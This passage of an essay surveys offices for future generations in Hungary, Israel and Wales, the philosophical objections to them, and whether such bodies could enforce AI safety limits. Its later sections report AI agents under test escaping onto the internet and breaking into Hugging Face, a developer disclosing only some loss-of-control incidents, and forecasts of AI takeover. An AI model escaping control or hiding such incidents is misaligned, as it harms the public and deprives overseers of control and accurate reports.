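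The officials also used their strongest powers sparingly. Fülöp seldom sued polluters, Shoham rarely delayed bills, and Howe opened two formal reviews in seven years. There is therefore little evidence of what an office could achieve by using such powers regularly.

### Why some offices close

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that regularly put the interests of future generations to a government or parliament. He found 25, in 17 countries, and sorted them by how they choose their members.

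| Type of body | Number found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent guardians, such as the Welsh commissioner | 9 | 4 |
| Committees inside parliament or government, such as Finland's Committee for the Future | 6 | 4 |
| Councils of employers, unions, campaigners and others | 10 | 8 |

A common explanation for the closures is that politicians get rid of offices powerful enough to annoy them. In *Future Thinking and Future Generations*, a paper for the UN Secretary-General, Steven and Francuz (2021) wrote that countries have generally tolerated these bodies "only when not wielding too much power". Rose scored each body on its powers, access to government and legal basis. Israel's commissioner and Hungary's first ombudsman scored highest, and neither office survived in its original form.

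In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) quotes Fülöp as saying that his office saved thousands of hectares of green land around Hungary's larger cities. Fülöp said this made him unpopular with property speculators, whom he called strong allies of several political parties.

But the four bodies with the lowest scores closed as well. Rose suggests that politicians may see a very weak office as superfluous. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, whose members protested about their lack of influence, lasted only from 1993 to 1995. Wales, however, closed its earlier Commissioner for Sustainable Futures for a different reason, to make way for the stronger office it has now.

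Institutions also seem able to hold some real powers and still survive for a long time. Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development dates from 1997, and the government must give reasons when it rejects the council's advice. The Welsh commissioner's formal recommendations have a similar effect.

Another explanation is that an office needs a place in the constitution to last. Rose says only the two Hungarian posts had one, and he concludes from the first that constitutional status does not necessarily protect an office. The first post is a weak test, because an ordinary law created it for Fülöp in 2007 and the constitution of the time didn't mention future generations. Fülöp's opponents could also rewrite the constitution without anyone else's votes. The deputy's post, which the present constitution names, has lasted since 2012, but Wales's office has lasted almost as long under an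 ordinary law. In Israel, the law remained in force for years while nobody held the post.

Constitutions helped more by giving judges a rule to apply. Hungary's Article P, Germany's Article 20a and Montana's right to a healthful environment all contributed to rulings against legislatures. According to *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024), 81 of the world's 196 constitutions mention future generations, but only about 32 of those impose a duty. Many of these clauses may have little effect. Tremmel cites a worldwide review in which Elizabeth Dirth found no apparent link between them and further laws or enforcement to implement them.

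A third possibility is that an office lasts only if living groups defend it. Rose cites Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, who concluded that these bodies need support from the public and from more than one party. The councils in his survey fit this explanation well. Belgium's council has voting members from employers' associations, unions, youth organisations, and environmental and development groups, all of which would lose a seat if the council closed. But most councils have modest powers, so they may have lasted partly because nobody sees them as a threat.

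Hungary and Israel suggest that these offices need organised supporters to survive, since campaigners organised in time to save a deputy's post in Hungary but too late in Israel. Wales fits this pattern less neatly because its commissioner has survived ten years without a large following, though no Welsh government has yet tried to close the office.

Tremmel thinks several people should lead such an office, because opponents can attack a single commissioner personally. When Howe took up her post, the leader of the Welsh Conservatives criticised her membership of the Labour Party and demanded that the Assembly choose the commissioner. A council might have avoided that attack, although Tremmel accepts that nobody can test whether a council would have saved Israel's commission.

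Of the three explanations, living support best accounts for what happened in Hungary and Israel, but the evidence is thin. In both countries, a strong office faced new political leaders who had not created it, so we can't separate the effect of its powers from the effect of the change in leadership. Rose's survey can't separate them either, because his score combines an office's powers with its legal protection.

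Even the guardians' poor survival rate could be a coincidence. If the type of body made no difference, four or fewer of the nine guardians would survive by chance about one time in seven. Two of the five that closed, in Hungary and Wales, had successors of the same type. Four of the seven countries that created a guardian still have one.

### Speaking for people who cannot choose you

Levin complained in Israel that nobody had elected the commissioner. That objection would apply even to a popular and well-protected office. Voters normally choose their representatives and can dismiss bad ones, but future people can do neither, nor can they object if a commissioner misjudges what they need.

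Who may speak for future people depends partly on why they should have a representative. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, distinguishes two reasons. The first is justice, because a representative may help to secure a fair share for future people. On this view, parliament should close the office if it doesn't help. The second is the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This would justify a representative even if he lost every argument. But future people will probably far outnumber the living, so giving each of them an equal vote would let their representatives decide almost everything.

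Reserving a few seats in parliament avoids that result but raises new difficulties. Andrew Dobson proposed that members of environmental groups should elect representatives of the future. In *Representing future generations*, Thompson (2010) objects that this would give those members two votes and everyone else one. He adds that environmental groups disagree among themselves and do not cover everything that matters to future people. He also argues that any fixed number of seats would be arbitrary.

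Other philosophers have looked for kinds of representation that do not depend on election. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, discuss three:

- Recognition by an audience: someone represents a group if the body he addresses accepts him in that role, as the Philippine Supreme Court accepted Oposa's young plaintiffs.
- Shared interests or commitments: a gay legislator can speak for gay people in districts that did not elect her, and a young person might speak for the unborn in the same way.
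- Typical judgement: a jury stands for the public because it decides roughly as other citizens would. An independent expert with a narrow brief might likewise decide as future people would.

Recognition describes how somebody becomes a representative, but a parliament could recognise a bad one. Shared interests are also a less reliable basis for representation than they look. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that young people may prefer flood defences that protect them soon to emission cuts whose benefits come much later. Evidence is mixed on whether young people care more about the future than older people do.

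A jury is the best comparison for the three offices, but the comparison holds only if an office has a clear task and is independent of politicians. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that Israel's commission had a clear task, because its remit was so broad. An office that parliament appoints, funds and can abolish isn't fully independent.

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) propose a test of hypothetical acceptance, which a representative passes if future people could be expected to accept it. The test rules out obvious impostors, such as an oil company claiming to speak for people in 2150. But to choose between two plausible candidates, we would still have to guess what future people think, which is the original difficulty.

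Perhaps the office doesn't need the permission of the unborn to represent them. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that some claims to represent people can be legitimate even if those people never authorised them. The representative's powers also matter, because a court judgment might bind the unborn, as Justice Leonen feared, but a report or a proposed law does not.

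Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, favour an ombudsman, who cannot punish or compel anyone. They think parliaments would accept such an office more readily, and that it would fit better with democratic principles and still have some effect.

Living citizens can also authorise the office through their parliament. Tremmel considers this enough, provided that parliament can later take the authority back. But Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that while putting an office in the constitution would make it harder to abolish, it could also weaken any legitimacy that comes from elected politicians being able to end it.

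### What future people will want

A representative also needs to know what to ask for. People in 2150 may not value national parks and may have little use for the fuels we save for them. They will also disagree with one another, as people do now, so there may be no single wish to represent.

Tremmel replies that we can predict future people's basic needs, such as air, water and food, even if we cannot predict their preferences. Thompson adds that they will not want to live with toxic chemicals or chronic disease. An official can defend a clean water supply without knowing who will drink from it or what those people will believe.

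The argument from basic needs supports much of what the offices did, including the Hungarian deputy's submission against unlimited wells. It doesn't help when two reasonable aims conflict. Tremmel describes how Fülöp used every legal means he had to stop a 50-megawatt power plant near Tokaj, a historic wine region and World Heritage Site. The plant would have burned biomass, a renewable fuel. Future Hungarians might benefit from cleaner energy or from an unspoiled landscape, and we can't tell from a list of basic needs which they would choose. In Wales, ministers and the commissioner used the same Act to argue for and against building data centres quickly.

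Tremmel suspects that this uncertainty helped bring down both the Hungarian and Israeli offices. He offers no direct evidence, but Levin's resentment of an official who told him what was best for future generations gives the suspicion some support.

According to Rose, Shoham tried to avoid guessing by keeping as many choices open as possible. Thompson develops a similar idea into a theory he calls democratic trusteeship, which holds that living people should act as trustees of the democratic process so that future citizens can decide for themselves. In the less demanding version, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. Thompson adapts this from John Locke, who thought people could claim land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. In the more demanding version, the living should increase that capacity as far as they can without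 reducing their own.

Thompson effectively turns the objection around by arguing that if we do not know what future people will want, we have reason to protect their ability to choose. He can also defend this duty without knowing what kind of democracy they will prefer. But the duty leaves out a lot. A country with honest elections and no clean groundwater would have kept its democratic process, though its citizens would have much less to decide about. Thompson's trustees could argue that irreversible damage removes choices, and he does say that democracy depends on robust social institutions. But if they extended the argument to pensions, aquifers and the climate, they would again have to decide which losses matter most.

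### Who the victim is

Another objection is that a harmful policy may not wrong any future person. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In an example that Tremmel quotes, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries. After that, life may be much worse than under conservation, though still well worth living.

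Suppose the community chooses depletion and Anna is born 250 years later. She has far less than people would have had if the community had conserved its resources, so she seems to have a complaint. But the policy also changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. A child conceived even a month later would have been a different person, and after 250 years these changes have reached every family. Anna would never have been born if the community had chosen conservation. Since her life is worth living, the policy has not made her worse off. The same is true of everyone else alive in her time, so it is hard to find anyone the policy wronged.

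Tremmel thinks Parfit relies on a strange idea of causation. Without the policy Anna would not exist, but the same is true of countless trivial events, and neither lawyers nor scientists would normally say that each of them caused her. Tremmel concludes that the non-identity problem doesn't apply to offices for future generations. This may not answer Parfit's argument, which only requires comparing the two outcomes. Anna doesn't exist in one of them, so she can't be better off in it.

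Thompson accepts the difficulty and looks for a duty that does not refer to particular individuals. His trustees must leave a working democracy to whoever lives in it. Basic needs can also ground such a duty. If everyone is entitled to clean water, a policy that poisons the supply is wrong whoever later drinks it, and nobody has to show that the drinkers would otherwise have been better off. This argument works well for severe harm but less well for Parfit's own example, in which people may have enough for a good life but much less than others could have had.

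Utilitarians can condemn depletion more directly, because they compare the total welfare in each outcome regardless of who enjoys it. Thompson objects that this reasoning gives voters little reason to care. The utilitarian view could also require a much larger population with a lower standard of living, as long as each extra life was worth living.

The problem matters more in court than in a commissioner's office. Even if Anna could sue today, she would struggle to show the personal injury that American federal courts require. Children who are already alive don't have this difficulty, because they exist whichever energy policy the government now chooses and can compare their own lives under each. An office legally required to protect groundwater does not have to identify a victim.

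### Present preferences under another name

The advocate may also be pursuing a cause of his own, a worry Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey attribute to the philosopher Anja Karnein. Nobody can ask the unborn whether they agree, so claiming to speak for them is a convenient way to promote a view that would attract less attention under one's own name. The advocate need not be dishonest, since a person who loves the countryside may sincerely believe that people in 2150 will love it too.

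A national office can also misrepresent the unborn by leaving most of them out. Steven and Francuz expect 85 per cent of the people yet to be born this century to live in Africa or Asia, and only 8 per cent to live in today's rich countries. Each of the three offices served a single nation, and Hungary's constitution refers to the nation's heritage. Thompson thinks this national focus becomes harder to defend over longer periods, because a country's future citizens may well descend from people who live elsewhere today.

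Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey recommend a clear mandate, outside scrutiny and regular contact with the public. These safeguards would make it easier to notice when a commissioner's argument has little to do with the future. The safeguards cannot show that the commissioner is right, but elected politicians also claim to act for our grandchildren and usually face fewer questions about how they know what our grandchildren will need.

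Thompson also considers assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who lack a commissioner's expertise but are more representative of the public. South Korea's panel on emissions targets is somewhat encouraging, since most of its members preferred earlier cuts even though they would bear the burden themselves.

### Which powers are easiest to justify

These objections become stronger as the office gains power over other people's decisions. A commissioner who reads documents and publishes an opinion leaves elected politicians free to disagree. Requiring politicians to reply is also easy to justify, because they still decide and only have to explain themselves.

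Tremmel would go further and let an office introduce bills, but not delay or stop them, making such offices "proposers, not preventers". He argues that nobody could reasonably accuse the office of dictatorship, because parliament would keep the final decision. He adds that many people can already block a law, and one more would slow down urgent action on problems such as climate change.

He admits that parliament would probably let most of these bills die in committee. The power could still be useful. Caney (2022), in *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*, points out that a reform that makes a significant difference can be worth having even if it leaves much of the problem unsolved. Fülöp's proposals led to several references to future generations in Hungary's constitution, and judges later used one to strike down laws.

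But a right to propose laws helps with only some kinds of broken promise. If a government has failed to act, a bill can require it to act, but if it is about to weaken an existing protection, somebody has to stop it. Hungary's groundwater rules and Montana's ban on considering greenhouse gases both weakened existing protections, and court rulings ended both.

Thompson is more willing to consider a power to block. His partial model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and defended the common people, who had little other representation. At the height of their power, the tribunes could veto laws and force the legislature to consider their proposals. A modern office with a veto would face every objection, because an unelected official would be overruling elected ones on behalf of people who never chose him and whose wishes he had to guess.

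Delay is easier to defend than a veto, but Tremmel still counts it as a way of blocking. Shoham used delay so quietly that no one can know how much it achieved.

Asking a court to enforce an existing law is a better compromise. The office would not impose its own view, because parliament would have written the rule and a judge would decide the case. The objection that we cannot know what future people will want is also much weaker if the law already specifies what to protect. This approach would not work with goals as vague as those in the Welsh Act, and critics of judicial power would still object to the rulings.

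The powers that are easiest to justify therefore overlap only partly with the ones that worked. Opinions and reports achieved most when somebody with more power adopted them, as Hungary's President did over groundwater. Court orders changed the law more directly, but living plaintiffs or other officials usually obtained them. Fülöp could apply to the Constitutional Court himself, but his legal successor dropped his challenge to the merger.

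## Could such a body enforce an AI safety commitment?

No country designed its future-generations office to police AI, though Israel's law covered risks from new technology. Researchers who study catastrophic risks have proposed bodies that would pay more attention to them, but most of these would have little power. The best way to judge whether such a body could make a government keep a promise about AI is to trace one broken promise through each type of office and then through the courts.

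### Proposals from researchers and the UN

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024; first published as a paper in 2018) sets out a staged plan. The plan would start with an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body of MPs and peers that has no legal powers and needs only ten interested members. Ministers would have to describe the long-term risks of every bill they introduced. Eventually a joint committee of both houses would check each government bill for its effects on future generations, as another committee already does for human rights. Any such institution would also have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, which could end civilisation or wipe out humanity. AI is one of the chapter's examples.

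They deliberately kept the powers weak because they thought politicians had quickly got rid of stronger institutions. They accepted that weak institutions might not protect future people properly, but thought a small step was better than none. They rejected Rupert Read's proposal for randomly chosen "Guardians" who could veto laws.

Much of the plan works only if the danger comes from a bill. A company can release a hazardous AI model without any new legislation, and a joint committee could then do little except hold hearings.

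Parliamentarians formed the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which registered in October 2017 and launched in January 2018 with the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair. *Aims*, a page on the group's website, lists catastrophic and existential risks among the subjects that short-term politics neglects. The group supported work on a bill, modelled partly on the Welsh Act, that Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords in 2020. *APPG for Future Generations impact report 2020 2021* lists proposals for a UK commissioner, a joint committee, and an assessment of how each change in policy or spending would affect future generations. The 2020 bill did not become law.

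The group relied on a few people and donors. By June 2022 it had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Sam Hilton ran its secretariat from 2019 to 2021, then worked on it one day a week until 2023. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), he wrote that he planned to wrap up.

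Even a large group of politicians may have little leverage. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose four reforms for governments in general. They do not discuss AI, but it is possible to work out what each reform would offer:

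- A research institute inside government could follow AI test results and warn ministers. Singapore already has an office that teaches civil servants to look for early signs of unlikely but very damaging events.
- A futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens could question experts and publish advice. The government could ignore the advice, at some cost to its reputation.
- A posterity impact statement would describe the long-term effects of a proposed law. It could expose a bill that loosened AI rules, but a minister who simply failed to enforce the rules would not have to write one.
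- An upper house of parliament for future generations could block such a bill. Its members would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

The pension idea would give members a reason to support slow improvements, but only a weak one to guard against a small chance of disaster. A 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that stopped all payments would reduce the expected value of a pension by only 1 per cent. John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative. Like Jones and colleagues, they prefer to start with weaker reforms that politicians are less likely to repeal.

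World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they promised to use the benefits of new technologies and reduce their risks through effective governance. The declaration is not binding, sets no limit on AI models and gives nobody a right to complain about a breach. The leaders also took note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy for future generations, and the General Assembly is due to review progress during the session that begins in September 2028. Another annex to the pact led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which assesses research but cannot inspect companies.

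### One broken promise

Suppose a country signs a treaty promising that no developer there will release an AI model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Parliament writes the limit into law. A company's safety team estimates the chance for its new model at 1 in 300. Managers change some of the assumptions, arrive at 1 in 2,000 and release the model. The minister has seen both figures but takes no action, because the company employs thousands of people and has rivals abroad.

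If the safety team is right, the model will cause about 3,300 deaths a year on average. But the odds are 299 to 1 against anyone dying in a given year, so there will probably be no victim to complain for a long time.

A commissioner who had the Welsh powers but oversaw national ministers would probably hear about the breach from a journalist or a worried employee. Former staff of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

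The commissioner could criticise the minister in public the same day. To see the minister's file, he would have to open a Section 20 review, and a law protecting commercial secrets might still keep the two estimates from him. He could not demand anything from the company. If the review took as long as Walker's energy review, he would report after nine to eleven months. The minister would then have to respond, but could choose an alternative course of action, such as a working group on AI testing, and the matter would end unless voters objected.

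新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the test scores of the company's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, nine months brings as much progress as seventeen months used to, and the company might have replaced the model before the commissioner published his report.

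An ombudsman with Hungary's pre-2012 powers could act sooner. An employee could complain to him directly, and he could demand the minister's file without opening a special review. If parliament gave him the powers over illegal AI releases that Fülöp had over illegal pollution, he could within days tell the company to stop, and then ask a judge for an urgent order.

The ombudsman would still need to persuade the judge that 1 in 300 was the better estimate, and he might have no right to the company's own test data. The minister's file might contain little more than a summary. The ombudsman's access to the Constitutional Court would not help either, because the minister has not made a law for the court to review. That access would help if the government later raised the legal limit to 1 in 100, because the ombudsman could then compare the new law with the old one, as Hungarian judges do in environmental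 cases, provided the constitution protected people from AI risks in a similar way.

Israel's commissioner could delay only bills, so his power would be useless once the company had released the model. Parliament could adapt it by requiring developers to give notice before a release and letting the office extend the waiting period. The office would then learn of the model before its release and could ask for more tests. Being able to delay a release would also give the office considerable bargaining power, because a company about to lose customers to a rival might agree to a safeguard to avoid a three-month wait. At the pace METR estimated, the company would lose as much progress in those three months as it would have lost in nearly six months before October 2025.

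The cost of delays to developers would make the power useful but also provoke opposition. The delays would annoy some of the richest companies in the world, rather than politicians as Shoham's did. They would achieve nothing permanent unless somebody used the time to find a problem and had the authority to act on it.

### Could young people sue?

If no office acted, a group of teenagers might ask a US federal court to make the government enforce the limit. They would first have to show that the government's failure to enforce it had injured them and that a court order could remedy the injury.

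The plaintiffs have not been harmed yet, so their injury would have to be a risk. If a disaster had a 1 in 300 chance of happening each year and would kill a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people at random, each plaintiff's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 2.4 million a year. That is a weak claim compared with that of the *Juliana* plaintiff who had sewage running through her home. If the model instead had a 1 in 300 chance of killing everyone, each plaintiff would face that risk, but so would everyone else, and the judges in *Juliana* disagreed about whether a disaster that harmed all citizens equally could give any of them standing.

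The US Supreme Court has also been strict about harm that has not happened yet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their communications. The court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk of harm as enough. The plaintiffs could not show that the government would spy on them, partly because surveillance is secret.

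Causation would be easier to prove than in a climate case in one respect, because the danger comes from one company's model rather than from emissions all over the world. But the teenagers would be suing the government, which would argue that a foreign rival was about to release a similar model anyway. They would have a better case if developers needed a licence, because the government would then have permitted the release, much as it permits drilling on federal land.

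A judge could order the minister to apply an existing limit, which is closer to what Montana's judges did than to the national plan sought in *Juliana*. Whether that would provide redress depends on how the company released the model. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people everywhere will have copies that no court can recall.

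The larger difference from climate cases is that the evidence is weaker. Governments publish their emissions, and scientists can measure how much the world has warmed. Even so, Germany's judges let the 2030 target stand because the remaining carbon budget was too uncertain. The probability of an AI disaster is much harder to establish. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. The two estimates in the example come from the same company but differ almost sevenfold, and there are no past disasters of this kind to check them against.

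Much of the best evidence is also secret. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain Anthropic's faster progress, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Plaintiffs can normally see the other side's documents only after a judge allows their case to proceed. The teenagers might therefore need the safety team's estimate to prove their injury but be unable to obtain it until they have done so.

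Legislators could simplify the evidence by regulating things that outsiders can check. Climate law does this when it limits tonnes of emissions, even though the harm comes from warming. An AI law could forbid a release until an independent tester had examined the model and filed the results. A judge could then see whether the company had complied without choosing between risk estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 2,000. However, a company might complete every required step and still release a dangerous model.

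Courts elsewhere might be more receptive. The Strasbourg court let an association sue over climate change without showing that any member had suffered exceptional harm. In Germany, plaintiffs might argue that copies of a dangerous model would eventually force the state to monitor everyone's computers, so inaction now threatens their freedom later. A similar argument won the *Neubauer* case, but AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget to show when the restrictions would arrive.

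Slow litigation would be a problem in any country. *Held* took nearly five years, and South Korea's court ruled four years after the first complaint. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but would probably want stronger evidence than the teenagers could obtain.

### If the danger is close

The argument for a proxy institution assumes that most of the victims are not yet born, but some forecasters now expect the critical period for AI to begin within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

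These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow it, first with an industry-wide pause and then under an international agreement. They do not think companies are on course to make such an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and they fear what will happen if it helps to build its successors.

Their biggest reason for the change was METR's study, which has a wide margin of error. METR's main estimate of 1.9 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

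The forecasts have also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration the group now thinks AI has caused. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, but adds that there are many sceptics.

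If the forecasters are even roughly right, the people most immediately at risk are diffuse rather than absent, since they are already alive and many can vote. Each could also lose far more than the 2 pounds that each of the 50 million stood to lose in the earlier example. If a model has a 1 in 300 chance of killing everyone, and a life is valued at 2 million pounds, roughly the figure the UK government uses when it plans safer roads, each person's expected loss is about 6,700 pounds. That is about two-thirds of the 10,000 pounds that each of the concentrated victims would lose.

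Most living voters still won't campaign. If joining costs 20 pounds, it is worthwhile only for someone who believes it will raise the chance of success by at least 1 in 333, and hardly anyone in a country of 50 million can believe that. Many people will also doubt the estimate or never hear about it. In Dai's terms, V could be very large while q is close to zero. An office could help by telling living voters about a danger to themselves, which is easier than persuading them to make sacrifices for people in 2150. In Wales, however, most of the public knew little about the Act after ten years.

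Some AI harms would still fall mainly on later people. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from being born. John and MacAskill point out that if humans last as long as a typical species, they have hundreds of thousands of years ahead. Living people have a strong reason to avoid extinction, but they may accept more risk than a representative of the future would. Somebody with an incurable disease might accept a 1 in 300 risk of extinction if AI could find a cure by 2028 instead of 2038. Someone due to be born in 2100 would gain almost nothing from the earlier cure, and would never be born if extinction occurred.

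The interests of living and future people could differ even more if AI systems, or a small group of people using them, took power irreversibly. The first generation might live comfortably and have little reason to object, while its descendants would be unable to change how they were governed. A representative of future generations would be most useful against this kind of harm, because the living might not resist it for their own sake.

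But a short timeline also leaves little time to set up an office to represent future generations. Hungarian campaigners waited eight years for their ombudsman. The UN will not review its declaration on future generations until at least September 2028. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the enforcers will mostly be institutions that exist now.

### The enforcers already at work

One of those institutions is the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records that Bonta formally demanded evidence from OpenAI on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, less than four months after the company announced the incident, when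 the Welsh commissioner would still have been gathering evidence.

Bonta sued on behalf of the people of California, so he did not need a plaintiff who had been personally harmed. He accuses OpenAI of violating the state's law on unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights a whole community shares. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the case seems to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

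Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). According to the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. A judge could use another count, for example the number of customers OpenAI misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

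California struggled to get evidence from OpenAI even though it had the power to demand it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. By that account, Hugging Face discovered the breach as a victim of concentrated harm, and discovery is the task a proxy institution would find hardest.

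California's approach might still work in the hypothetical case, even though the model has not attacked anyone. If the company told customers that the risk was 1 in 2,000 and hid its own team's estimate of 1 in 300, an attorney general could accuse it of deception. He wouldn't have to prove which estimate was right, but he would have to learn that the hidden one existed. California also elects its attorney general separately, so he can act when the national government does not.

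Present victims influence which cases reach court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office emphasises the marketing of ChatGPT to children in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that private plaintiffs blame the chatbot for delusions, suicides and violent crimes. Some remedies for present harms would also reduce later risks. Better monitoring of AI agents, for example, might stop a small escape now and a catastrophic one in 2030. Age checks on a chatbot, however, would not help prevent a permanent loss of control.

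California's complaint does include larger dangers, quoting current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But the case began with an attack on an identifiable company, and a less visible danger might not have led to an investigation.

### What a stronger office would need

Such a body would first need technical evidence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British AI rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop dangerous activity. An office for future generations couldn't obtain evidence that the government has no right to see.

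The office would need developers' test results before a release, prompt reports of incidents and a confidential way for employees to contact it. California's experience suggests that a right to demand documents is not enough. The law could treat a model as over the limit until the company hands over the evidence, so that withholding evidence would delay the release. Some details would have to stay secret because they might help criminals or rivals, but the office could publish its conclusion and show the evidence to a judge.

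The office should also be able to sue both the company and the minister without proving that it was harmed itself. This right would achieve little if the duty were as vague as the Welsh one, so parliament would have to define which tests a developer must pass and what the minister must do if it fails. If a new commissioner drops a case, as Fülöp's successor did, an outside group should be able to continue it.

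Money matters more for AI than for most of the earlier offices' work. Hiring a few specialists at AI company salaries could use up much of the Welsh commissioner's £1.6 million a year. Parliament could fund the office through a levy on large developers, fixed for several years at a time, so that neither ministers nor the companies could cut its income after an unwelcome report. A commissioner should also stay in the post until a successor takes over.

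The procedure would have to be much faster than a Section 20 review. A developer might give 30 days' notice of a release, and the office might have the first ten days to examine the test results. If the office found a serious problem, it could ask a judge for a temporary halt, and the judge, with independent technical advisers, would have to decide before the notice expired. The office could not stop a release on its own, which would answer some objections to giving an unelected official a veto. Developers would still complain that rivals abroad were gaining on them, so the treaty would work better if every member required the same notice.

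An ordinary AI regulator could have all these powers even if its mandate didn't mention future generations. But complaints about present problems, such as fraud, chatbots and lost jobs, could take up all its time, and it would probably receive far more of them than Fülöp's office did. Some of its staff would need a separate duty to investigate dangers that nobody had complained about.
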